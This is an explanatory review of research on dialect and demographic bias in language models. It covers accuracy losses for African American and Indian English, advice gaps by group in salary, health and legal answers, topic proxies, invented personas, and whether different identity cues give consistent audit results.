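| BoolQ, Gemma 2B | 71.3% | 67.7% | 68.1% | 14.1% | 13.1% |
| BoolQ, GPT-4o mini | 87.7% | 85.8% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| MMLU, Gemma 2B | 34.1% | 34.2% | 34.7% | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| MMLU, GPT-4o mini | 71.5% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

Gemma 2B's result on MMLU depends on which questions are counted. The model lost 15.6% of its correct SAE answers when the questions were in AAE, yet its overall accuracy didn't fall. Most MMLU questions have four options, so a model that gets 34% right is guessing much of the time, and almost any rewording will make some right guesses wrong and some wrong ones right. The 15.6% figure covers only questions that the model got right in SAE, so it includes the losses but not the gains.

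Pan and colleagues prefer the narrower measure because it picks out questions that the model can answer. It helps find where dialect causes a model to make mistakes, but a user wants to know how often the answer will be wrong. Writing in AAE or Indian English lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about two to three percentage points on both tests.

A few dialect rules caused much of the loss. The most harmful included leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, using "y'all", and using "it" where SAE has "there", as in "It's a man at the door". In questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss. So two AAE speakers could get answers of different quality if only one of them tends to leave out "is".

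The models in this test are small and old by current standards, and Pan and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for newer or larger ones. They also think they may have underestimated the problem, because another study found larger losses with AAE written by people than with AAE produced by the same software.

### Whether people write to chatbots in dialect

All of this affects users only if they type in dialect, and there seems to be no published count of how many do. Searches found no figure for AAE as a share of messages, conversations or users in papers on dialect bias, studies of donated chat histories, company usage reports, or the public logs that *ShareChat* (2025) describes, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

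Such a count is difficult because WildChat lacks data on race and outsiders can't run a dialect detector on the messages that companies hold. The companies' reports sort conversations into fixed categories and release only summary statistics, according to *How people use ChatGPT*, a study of donated chat histories. Donated histories would be the best source if American donors reported their race and whether they speak AAE.

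Even with the right data, false alarms would be a problem. Suppose that 1% of messages in a log contain AAE, and that a detector finds all of them but also flags 2% of the rest. About two-thirds of the flagged messages would contain no AAE. Some of the correctly flagged messages would contain AAE that the user hadn't written, such as song lyrics or a friend's text pasted in for advice.

The result would also depend heavily on whether the study counts messages or users. A user who typed exactly as the people in Dunlap and McCoy's interviews talk would use one of the seven features in 10% of sentences. If sentences are independent, a two-sentence message from this user would contain a feature about 19% of the time, and a set of twenty such messages would contain at least one 98% of the time. A count of messages could therefore make dialect look uncommon even if most AAE speakers eventually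 revealed it.

The indirect evidence comes mainly from speech. *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022) studied Black older adults from lower-income backgrounds using a voice assistant to find health information. The title is a participant's description of the experience. *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities* (Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 19 speakers about language technologies more broadly and found that they often had to adapt their speech to make these products work.

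Newswise's *Machine Listening: Making Speech Recognition Systems More Inclusive* describes an experiment that compared how another 19 Black adults spoke to a voice assistant with how they spoke to friends, relatives and strangers. The experiment measured speaking rate and pitch, which typed text doesn't have. All the participants had already had problems with voice technology, so they may have been unusually likely to adapt their speech.

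It is hard to know whether the same people would change their grammar when typing. Voice assistants often transcribe AAE incorrectly, which gives speakers a practical reason to avoid it. That reason is weaker with typed chatbots, which usually interpret AAE correctly. But schools teach people to write in SAE, and many may use it out of habit for anything that feels like a form or a search box. People write AAE to each other on Twitter, but they may write differently to a chatbot.

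### Preferences about the chatbot's own language

Studies of how Black Americans want chatbots to write are easier to find, but they concern the chatbot's dialect rather than the user's. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky et al., 2025) showed short videos to 498 Black Americans who speak AAE and asked about hard-to-notice details, such as the colour of a watch. A simulated chatbot suggested answers in SAE for one video and in AAE for the other. Participants accepted more suggestions from the SAE version, trusted it more and preferred it overall.

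Someone can text in AAE and still find it strange or insulting when a machine replies in AAE, so disliking such replies doesn't show that AAE speakers write to chatbots in SAE. Basoah and colleagues asked participants how often they use AAE, but only to confirm that they were speakers. To measure what participants type to chatbots, the question would have to be about chatbots specifically.

The quality of the imitation may also matter. Finch and colleagues had AAE speakers rate chatbots that wrote or spoke in AAE. The written versions were often rated lower than a standard English chatbot, but adding an African American voice and some AAE features improved the ratings of spoken ones. This suggests that the raters weren't simply objecting to a machine using AAE.

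### How researchers produce dialect for tests

Nobody has a collection of real chatbot messages in African American English, so researchers create test prompts by converting standard English with rules, asking a language model to translate it, or starting from tweets.

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE, a rule-based program whose rules come from a database that linguists compiled mainly from spontaneous speech. The program applies each rule with a set probability, and deliberately applies uncommon rules more often than speakers do to test the model harder. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes the results a poor estimate of what an ordinary speaker would experience. Native speakers of several dialects, including AAE and Indian English, checked samples of the program's output.

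*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza et al., 2026) asked native speakers, linguists where possible, to reassess the same database for eight national varieties of English other than American. Their ratings of how common each feature is among users matched the database only 34% of the time. They found many of the sentences produced by the rules exaggerated or old-fashioned. One Irish example used "Thou have any tips" in a question about tidying a linen closet, although nobody in Ireland would normally say "thou" today. The rules also changed only grammar, so the Irish example kept "linen closet" instead of using "hot press". The study did not cover AAE, but the criticism of the method probably applies to it too.

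Translation by a language model avoids rigid rules but introduces the model's distortions of the dialect. Dunlap and McCoy asked three models to produce interviews and tweets in AAE and compared them with the human versions. In the interviews, all three used habitual *be* and multiple negation less than half as often as the speakers did. One model left out "is" and "are" almost twice as often as people do but hardly ever wrote "ain't". Finch and colleagues found a different distortion in GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, which relied most on spellings that imitate pronunciation. When told to use strong AAE, the models averaged more than three such spellings per chatbot turn.

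The invented interviews in Dunlap and McCoy's study were also full of absent fathers, gangs and poverty, with basketball or the army as a way out. Such content is less of a risk when a model only translates a fixed question about weight loss. It would be a serious problem in a probe that asked a model to invent a whole conversation by an AAE speaker, because the model being tested might react to the poverty rather than the dialect.

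Real tweets have none of these errors, but the choice of tweets matters. The 2,019 tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, and that Kondapally and colleagues reused, come from a set limited to tweets that a statistical model was 99.9% confident were in AAE. Like the threshold for choosing distinctively Black names, this cutoff makes the cue unmistakable. It does so by excluding the lighter AAE that many speakers may write most of the time. The larger collection the tweets were drawn from also dates mostly from 2013, and slang and spelling have changed since.

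*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduced a much larger set, REAL-AAE, with 17,479 tweets from that collection. Gemini 3 Flash translated each human-written tweet into SAE and then back into AAE. If a model judges the original and the back-translation differently, the translation may have changed the meaning, so researchers can exclude that tweet when measuring bias. Three native speakers checked 2,000 examples for meaning and naturalness. All three gave the same judgement on whether the meaning had survived in 91.3% of cases, but this doesn't show how many translations were accurate.

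The new set improves the AAE side of the comparison and makes a result less likely to depend on a few odd sentences. But its SAE versions are machine-generated, whereas people wrote the SAE versions of the earlier 2,019 tweets. REAL-AAE also still consists of tweets, which seldom contain the kinds of requests people make to chatbots, such as asking for a cover letter or help with a rash.

The ReDial benchmark comes closer to what users type, since AAE speakers rewrote about 1,200 reasoning prompts for it. But the researchers asked them to use AAE, so the prompts show how speakers might phrase a request in AAE, not whether they would choose to. Researchers could find out by giving speakers a task and a chatbot without mentioning dialect.

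### Indian English, code-mixing and German dialects

Dialect tests outside the United States often borrow the design of the AAE experiments, although the groups differ greatly. Some members of a US minority speak AAE, while Indian English is an ordinary variety in a country with a huge number of chatbot users, and many of its speakers have no other English to switch to. Dialect may therefore be a more common cue in India, though nobody appears to have counted it in chatbot logs there either.

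Bias against other dialects also seems weaker than bias against AAE. The University of Chicago reports that preliminary tests by Hofmann's team found similar prejudice against Indian and Appalachian English, but "none so stark" as that against AAE. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. According to Abdullah and Orji's summary, the models mostly replied in SAE, and native speakers found the replies to less prestigious varieties more stereotyping and condescending. Because the models were replying to people's own messages, the study is closer to chatbot use than tests that ask for adjectives.

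Many Indians also mix Hindi and English in one sentence. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose 20 restaurants from a list of 100 Indian and 100 American ones. They compared requests that mixed the two languages, such as "Arre yaar, I'm dying of hunger. Kahan milta hai tasty food?", with requests in Southern American English.

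| Model | Extra Indian restaurants for Indian English | Extra Indian restaurants for mixed Hindi and English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The larger of OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant difference between the dialects. So the effect isn't inevitable, and it may not be harmful when it occurs. A hungry person who writes partly in Hindi might be pleased to see more Indian restaurants or might be tired of them, but a bad list would do little harm. The requests also differed in more than language. "Dying of hunger" is more urgent than "hungry", and ChatGPT wrote the mixed requests, although the researchers checked them.

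The right answer to many other questions depends on the user's country, so a model that assumed a user writing Indian English was in India would often help, though it would be wrong about Indians living in London or Chicago. Models may also not recognise the dialect reliably. Oh and colleagues asked 17 models to identify the variety of English in a conversation. The best averaged only about 70% accuracy, and models often mistook Indian English for British.

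A variety's prestige can matter as much as the group it signals. In Abdullah and Orji's housing test, models associated Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than SAE, including "corrupt" for tenants and, most strongly, "foreign" for neighbours. They associated Nigerian Standard English, the more formal variety, with fewer negative adjectives than SAE. Both varieties suggest a Nigerian speaker, so nationality alone can't explain the difference. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and native speakers only checked them, so the result may partly reflect how that model writes Pidgin.

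German dialects mainly indicate region, not race or nationality. Kondapally and colleagues describe a study by Bui and co-authors in which models attributed more negative traits to writers of certain German dialects than to writers of Standard German. Such a stereotype could hurt a Bavarian job applicant if the model processed text they had written in dialect. But German speakers learn to write the standard language at school and mostly use written dialect in private messages, so chatbots may rarely receive it. Even if the gap in laboratory tests were as large as the one for AAE, it could affect far fewer requests.

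## Real conversations used as cues

The method closest to ordinary use places a real chatbot conversation before a neutral question, as in the Cadillac example. The users in these conversations reported their gender, ethnicity and age, so researchers can compare the average answers for different groups over thousands of conversations. The cue is the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies, whereas dialect tests mostly use text that nobody wrote to a chatbot.

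### Five kinds of question

Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset, and put them before five sets of questions.

| Subject | Questions | Example | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 102 | Whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache | How often the model advises seeking care |
| Law | 100 | Whether an employee can refuse phone tracking | How often the answer favours the user |
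| Government benefits | 100 | Whether a veteran's relative qualifies for life insurance | How often the model says the user is eligible |
| Politics | 132 | Whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent | How often the answer fits a liberal view |
| Salary | 100 | What a data scientist should ask a New York start-up for | The recommended figure in dollars |

A doctor checked that the right answers did not depend on the user, but only for the medical questions. The researchers took the rules for benefits from an official US website and used ChatGPT to help write the political and salary questions. Some political questions, such as whether school vouchers improve results, have no settled answer. This matters less because the study measured whether a model answered everyone alike, not whether its answers were correct.

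Kearney and colleagues tested the open models Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. For medicine and law, they kept the version of each question that the model was least certain about. A cue is most likely to change an answer when the model is uncertain, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for typical questions.

To estimate the gap between two groups, the researchers fitted a statistical model. In simplified form, it is

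log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × group + controls,

where *p* is the probability of a given answer, such as advice to see a doctor, and *b* is the gap. The controls include the type of conversation and usually some of the user's other characteristics, such as age.

### Many detectable differences, mostly small

On some subjects, the answers for Black and White users, or for women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

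The differences were often in a consistent direction. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users, but more often told Black, Hispanic and Asian users to seek medical care. They were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for benefits. Women, non-binary people and Hispanic users got more liberal answers to political questions, while Black users got more conservative ones. Older users also got more conservative answers and lower salary recommendations, and were less often told to seek medical care.

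The largest average salary gap was just over $400, which is 0.4% of a $100,000 salary. For the yes-or-no questions, the gender and ethnicity charts extend only to a *b* of about 0.1 in either direction. If a model would otherwise say yes half the time, a *b* of 0.1 raises that to 52.5%. With thousands of conversations, a statistical test can detect differences this small, so detecting gaps on "more than half of the questions" doesn't show that the gaps were large.

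On legal questions, groups that got more favourable answers from one model tended to get less favourable ones from the other (correlation −0.52). The two models' biases were much more alike for medicine (0.68) and politics (0.81).

The vast majority of PRISM's Black participants come from Africa, and the researchers did not try to separate race from region. A gap between Black and White users in this study may therefore reflect differences between, say, Nigerian and British participants, so it is weak evidence about African Americans. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by using only conversations with people in the United States.

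### Where the conversations come from

The conversations in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) come from a paid research task. The researchers recruited English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and paid them £9 an hour. They asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial. Participants rated replies from up to four models and continued with the one they liked best. The replies were short because the researchers told the models to use no more than 50 words.

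About 61% of the conversations came from the values and controversy tasks, and the task instructions strongly affected what people discussed. Participants talked about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict more often when they had to choose something controversial, and about recipes and travel more often when they could choose anything. Kearney and colleagues would have preferred to use only the free conversations, but there were too few.

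The second main source is the Community Alignment Dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built at Meta to study how preferences differ between people (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They hired participants in five countries through a data-labelling platform and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The median participant completed 26 conversations of two to four turns. The dataset has 26,521 conversations in English, all with people in India or the United States. About three-quarters of these begin with a message that the researchers supplied, such as a request for cafés in Pondicherry.

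Supplied opening messages are unrealistic, but they let Tonneau and colleagues compare Black and White participants who had started with the same message, so the topic was roughly the same. This removes variation in what people ask about, one of the main ways real groups might differ.

The chatbot's side of a conversation can also reveal something about the user. In the Community Alignment Dataset, participants chose between replies that the researchers had made diverse in their values. If someone grieving picks a reply that mentions faith instead of a secular one, the conversation then contains a hint about that person's religion, though they typed nothing about it.

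Both datasets contain text that real people wrote, but neither is a sample of everyday use. Participants in the Community Alignment Dataset were told to stay anonymous, and Kirk and colleagues removed identifying information from PRISM, so the histories lack the pasted résumés and email signatures that often give a chatbot the user's name. PRISM probably also contains far more argument about abortion than ordinary chats.

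The final question is artificial in both cases. A user who has been discussing abortion suddenly asks about a headache, in the same words as every other user. Real follow-up questions would usually be more closely related to the conversation, and different people would phrase them differently.

### How much topic and emotion predict

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), with both datasets and three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used 50 questions on each of the five subjects. Where salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On the other subjects, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about two and a half questions out of 50.

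Individual conversations made a much bigger difference. Recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between conversations, and the share of "yes" answers differed by up to 50 percentage points. Group membership accounted for little of this variation.

To find out what it was, the researchers measured features of each conversation, including its topic, length, politeness, reading ease and 27 emotions. They then used a regression to predict the model's answers from these features and the user's demographics. The regression chooses the coefficients *β* that minimise

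Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + *λ*₁Σ|*β*| + *λ*₂Σ*β*²,

where *y* is the model's average answer after a conversation and *ŷ* is the prediction. The last two terms penalise large coefficients, so features that add little to the prediction shrink towards zero.

The table gives the largest coefficient of each type for salary.

| Conversations | Model | Topic | Demographics | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Gemma | $4,612 | $96 | $79 |
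| Community Alignment | Llama | $4,221 | $85 | $107 |
| Community Alignment | Qwen | $2,740 | $76 | $104 |
| PRISM | Gemma | $733 | $212 | $41 |
| PRISM | Llama | $1,448 | $117 | $135 |
| PRISM | Qwen | $67 | $54 | $42 |

Topic was usually the strongest predictor, and emotion was about as weak as demographics. Qwen's results for PRISM were an exception, where no predictor of any type was strong.

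However, the columns are probably not on the same scale. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe every coefficient as the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. No topic accounts for more than 1% of the Community Alignment conversations, and a yes-or-no feature that rare has a standard deviation of about 0.1 at most. A coefficient of $4,612 would then mean that one topic changed the salary by at least $46,000, more than twice the largest difference between any two conversations. The topic figures are more likely to be the full effect of a topic. For a group that includes half the users, the full effect would be twice the figure in the table, which is still much smaller than the effect of topic in the Community Alignment Dataset.

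A simpler comparison avoids this problem. The researchers took pairs of PRISM users and calculated how far apart Gemma's salary recommendations were on average.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Discussing different topics adds about $180 to the salary gap between two users, while belonging to different groups adds at most $14. But two users from the same group who discuss the same topic still get salaries almost $1,500 apart. Topic labels and groups therefore don't account for most of the salary variation in PRISM. One reason may be that PRISM has only 22 topic labels, so a label such as "job search" can cover both a waiter and an executive.

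### When a topic stands in for a group

Some of the topic effects are intuitive. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about tight budgets or looking for work led to lower ones. Others are puzzling, such as the finding that users who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

An effect like this can produce a gap between groups even if the model has no information about which group the user belongs to. In PRISM, women and non-binary people discuss pets more than men do. Suppose that 10% of women and 5% of men mention pets, and that mentioning pets raises the chance of being advised to see a doctor by ten percentage points. Women will then get this advice half a percentage point more often than men, even though the model isn't reacting to gender.

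This explanation fits other evidence that the models were not responding to a guess about the user. Even Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, struggled to infer most attributes from PRISM conversations. Telling Llama and Qwen to avoid bias based on user characteristics nearly eliminated the significant group differences for politics. It had no such effect on salary or benefits, which makes sense if the models were reacting to topics such as pets rather than to the user's gender.

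The evidence that topic explains the group gaps is weaker, though. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographics fell by an average of only 14%. Averaging their figures by dataset gives a drop of about 7% for PRISM and 21% for the Community Alignment Dataset. If groups got different answers because they chose different topics, we would expect the larger drop in PRISM, because its participants chose their own topics and most of those in the Community Alignment Dataset did not. But PRISM's broad topic labels may hide part of the effect.

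Studies can also disagree on the direction of a gap. Neplenbroek and colleagues found slightly lower salary recommendations for younger users, and suggest that this is partly because younger users talk more about looking for work. Kearney and colleagues had found lower recommendations for older users, also with PRISM but with different models and statistical controls. Neither result is enough to support a general claim about age.

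### How social class affects what people write

PRISM records education and employment but not social class. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) asked 1,000 people in the United States and Britain to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder and to copy in their last ten requests to a chatbot. The 6,482 requests they collected are closer to everyday use than the PRISM conversations, because participants were supposed to have written them before the study. Participants could still leave out embarrassing requests or invent new ones.

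| Position on the ladder | Average words per request | Concreteness, from 1 to 5 | Requests with a greeting or similar phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (steps 1–3) | 27.0 | 2.66 | 6.3% |
| Middle (steps 4–7) | 22.3 | 2.63 | 5.1% |
| Upper (steps 8–10) | 18.4 | 2.57 | 4.3% |

Upper-class participants wrote significantly shorter requests than lower-class ones. Their language was also more abstract, though the difference was tiny on a five-point scale. The paper's summary associates lower status with saying "hello" and "thank you", but that difference was not statistically significant in the paper's analysis.

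The topics differed more visibly. On money, lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt, and upper-class participants asked how long to invest. On work, lower-class participants wanted jobs that need no degree, while upper-class participants wanted advice on leading a team. Requests about travel destinations formed a distinct group only among upper-class participants.

Much the same topics raised or lowered salary recommendations in the experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues. A poorer user who has just asked about debt might therefore get a lower figure than a richer user who has been planning a holiday, even for the same job offer. Nobody has tested this directly. Education, which is related to class, was among the attributes that made the least difference to the models' answers, which is some evidence against a large effect.

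Class also affects how a user might phrase the final question, but the usual experiment keeps that question the same for everyone. It will therefore miss any effect that the question's own length or abstraction has on the model's response.

### Conversations written by models

Real conversations with demographic information are expensive to collect, so some researchers have a language model play the user. Weeber and colleagues tested these invented conversation histories alongside PRISM conversations. A model asked to write as a member of a group may make that membership much more obvious than a real person would.

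*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 invented personas with real respondents and found that the models playing them overemphasised race and used too much culturally coded language. According to Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, a model playing a 50-year-old African American woman brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but the 141 people surveyed talked more about work, parenting, volunteering and their health.

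*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found similar problems. Models often described Black personas in terms of resilience, and non-White personas in terms of heritage and culture. The models also sometimes switched languages, but only when playing Hispanic personas.

These studies mostly asked personas to describe themselves, which invites talk about identity. A model playing someone who needs help with a spreadsheet might exaggerate less. But Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that models accurately inferred users' attributes from synthetic conversations in earlier work, whereas they struggle with real ones, and exaggeration could explain the difference. A probe that uses invented histories may find a larger group gap than real users would experience, or one that depends on mentions of gospel music rather than on anything most Black users write.

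Checking the invented text for quality may not catch this. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants compared ten personas written by a model with ten by human–computer interaction specialists who had little experience of creating personas. The participants found the model's personas clearer, more informative and more consistent, but also more stereotypical. A reviewer who looks only for clear and consistent writing could therefore prefer the less realistic text.

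## Do different cues for the same group give the same result?

Most studies test one kind of cue, and each study uses its own questions, models and scoring. If one study finds a large effect of stated identity and another finds almost no effect of names, the difference could come from the cues, the questions or the models. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by asking the same models the same questions with several kinds of cue.

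Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names, stated identities, dialect and real conversations in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, the latest version, under a new title, of the paper with the weight-loss example. They took 501 questions from the set by Kearney and colleagues and expanded them into 14,440 questions about health, salaries and legal rights by varying details such as the wording or the city. Each question appeared once without a cue, once in African American English (AAE), and once with each of 600 names, 400 conversations and 23 statements of identity. They used the resulting 14.8 million prompts to test GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

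### Whether the same answers shift

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how far a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then checked whether different cues shifted the same answers. The table uses an invented example with four symptoms and gives the share of answers that advise seeing a doctor, with the shift in brackets.

| Symptom | No cue | Name | Stated identity | Dialect |
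|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 20% | 22% (+2) | 24% (+4) | 26% (+6) |
| Rash | 40% | 44% (+4) | 48% (+8) | 42% (+2) |
| Back pain | 60% | 66% (+6) | 72% (+12) | 68% (+8) |
| Dizziness | 80% | 88% (+8) | 96% (+16) | 84% (+4) |

If *a* and *b* are the shifts that two cues produce on a question, and *ā* and *b̄* are their averages, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) ÷ √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²].

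The stated identity shifts every answer twice as far as the name does, so both cues affect the same questions most, and the correlation between their effects is 1. The name and the dialect each add five points on average, but the correlation between their effects is 0 because the questions the name affects most are no more likely than others to be strongly affected by the dialect.

The real correlations, averaged over the models, were as follows.

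| Shifts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, two lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same group, conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, conversations and other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Same group, average over different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

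Psychologists expect two measures of the same thing to agree (convergent validity) and measures of different things to differ (discriminant validity). The cues do badly by this standard, because changing the form of the cue altered the pattern of answers much more than changing the user's race did. Tonneau and colleagues therefore conclude that such probes lack construct validity.

The correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users could mean that the cue fails to convey race, or that the model infers the user's race but does not use it in its answers. The high correlation is not a fault in itself, because on questions where race should not matter, a perfectly fair model would shift its answers equally for both groups, and the correlation would be 1.

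Each shift also combines two effects:

shift = effect of the cue's form + effect of the group it signals.

Black and White names have the same form, so any reaction to simply having a stored name makes the shifts they cause in the model's answers more correlated. If the model reacts differently to names and statements in general, that reaction also makes the shifts from a Black name and from the statement "User is a Black male" less correlated. Subtracting the White shift from the Black shift on each question, separately for names and for statements, would remove the effect of form. Correlating the two sets of differences would show more directly whether race changes the answers in the same way when a name implies it as when a statement gives it.

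Part of the low figure for dialect may be random variation. In each run, the shift for a list of Black names is an average over 100 names, while the shift for dialect comes from a single translation of the question. GPT-5.2 had only one run, so its share of "yes" answers to a dialect question was either 0% or 100%. Its share for a question without a cue was also either 0% or 100%, but random error in those answers makes the cues look more alike. If GPT-5.2 happens to answer "no" without a cue to a question that it usually answers "yes", every cue will seem to push it towards "yes".

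Tonneau and colleagues repeated some requests five times to check how much GPT-5.2's answers vary. The average answer under each cue varied 5 to 18 times less between runs than between cues. This is good evidence that the form of a cue affects the average answer, but an average over many questions is much more stable than the answer to a single question. Running the dialect questions a second time and correlating the two sets of answers would show how high the figure of 0.49 could have been.

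In the same check, GPT-5.2 advised medical care in 72% to 92% of cases and recommended an average salary of $81,700 to $93,600, depending on the form of the cue.

### When the gap changes direction

Bias auditors usually care more about the gap between groups than about these shifts. Tonneau and colleagues measured this gap by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. They calculated the ratio for each cue in nine combinations of model and subject. The table gives the lowest and highest ratio for each combination.

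| Advice | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.993 to 1.077 | 0.983 to 1.025 | 1.001 to 1.075 |
| Legal | 0.959 to 1.024 | 0.950 to 1.000 | 0.984 to 1.063 |
| Salary | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.920 to 1.006 |

In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The exception was OLMo 2 on health. For gender, the direction also reversed between cues in eight of the nine combinations.

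Some of these reversals are tiny. Llama's legal answers count as a reversal, but their highest ratio rounds to 1, so the results range from a 5% disadvantage for Black users to practically no difference. GPT-5.2's lowest salary ratio means that Black users got 0.1% less, or about $90 on a salary of $90,000. Only three of the nine combinations had one cue that favoured Black users by at least 1% and another that favoured White users by at least 1%.

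Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how often an audit with only one cue would mislead. For each combination, they identified the conclusion most cues supported (better outcomes for Black users, better outcomes for White users, or no difference) and counted the cues that gave a different result. The share of cues that differed was 32.4% for race and 22.6% for gender.

They describe these as cases in which a single-cue audit would get the direction of the gap wrong. That is slightly too strong, because a cue that shows no difference also counts as disagreeing with a majority that shows one. The majority also favours names, because the three name lists count as separate cues and nearly always agree, while dialect counts only once. This helps explain why names rarely departed from the majority, whereas dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race. A second method, which gave more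 weight to the more precise estimates, produced the same rates, but it would also favour names because many more prompts contain them.

The dialect ratio has a further problem because it compares AAE with the original question, which is in Standard American English (SAE) and has no cue. It therefore measures personalization rather than a gap between groups.

Tonneau and colleagues chose this comparison because a dialect associated with White speakers would also signal region or class. They argue that SAE works as a White reference because Llama and OLMo 2 guessed "White" for nearly all questions without a cue. But GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown", so the argument doesn't apply to the strongest model they tested. Rewording the questions in another dialect or in informal SAE, much as Hofmann and colleagues did with their texts, would help separate a reaction to AAE from a reaction to unusual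 wording.

### Whether the model recognises the group

The cues disagree partly because models connect some of them with race much more readily than others. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts again and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or Unknown. They told the models that most prompts contained demographic cues and that they should guess even if the signals were weak. The table gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which each model answered "Black".

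| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Names, Rosenman list | 35.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Names, Tzioumis list | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Names, Elder and Hayes list | 8.6% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Conversations, PRISM | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Conversations, Community Alignment | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 was four times as likely to recognise race from the names on the Rosenman list, such as Jamarius and Quanisha, as from those on the Elder and Hayes list, such as Byron and Vernon. Yet the two lists produced almost the same shifts, which is further evidence that the models were mostly reacting to something other than the race they recognised.

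Low recognition can hide a strong bias, as it did for the women whom a model took for men. A model might recommend less to every user it took to be Black, and never take a White user to be Black. If it recognised 99% of Black users when they stated their identity but only 10% from their names, the gap between Black and White users would be about ten times larger with statements than with names. An auditor who used only names might conclude that the model was almost fair. The smaller gap would still be accurate for users whose names are the model's only cue.

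The models made these guesses only because the researchers asked for them. Tonneau and colleagues treat the guesses as a rough indication of how strongly a model associates a cue with a group, not as evidence of how the model works internally.

### Reading level and other accompanying features

Cues also change the text in ways that have nothing to do with race. Tonneau and colleagues summarised these changes with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a standard estimate of the US school grade needed to read a text:

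grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59.

The questions averaged grade 6.1 without a cue. AAE lowered this to 5.4, names raised it to about 7.3, stated identities to 7.7, and conversations to between 10.6 and 11.2. To see which differences mattered, the researchers fitted an equation for each model and subject. In simplified form, it is

answer = usual answer to that question + *b*₁ × (model guesses Black) + *b*₂ × (cue is Black) + *b*₃ × grade.

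Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations. For GPT-5.2, each extra grade was associated with a salary recommendation $254 lower, so a preceding conversation, which adds about five grades, would lower it by roughly $1,200. For the other two models, a higher grade was associated with higher salary recommendations, so more complex text does not consistently lead to better or worse advice across models.

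Statistical significance means little here because there are so many prompts. GPT-5.2's legal answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points per grade of reading level. The reading-level effect may also reflect other differences between prompts. Conversations raise the grade far more than any other cue, so the equation largely compares prompts with a conversation to prompts without one, and these differ in much more than sentence length. Neplenbroek and colleagues later measured topic and emotion in such conversations and found that topic best predicted the advice.

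The model's guess about race was significant in seven of the nine combinations, and each time had a larger effect than the race the researchers had intended to signal. When GPT-5.2 guessed that a user was Black, it recommended a salary $1,239 higher than when it guessed White. The intended race added only $238. The other two models also recommended higher salaries when they guessed that a user was Black.

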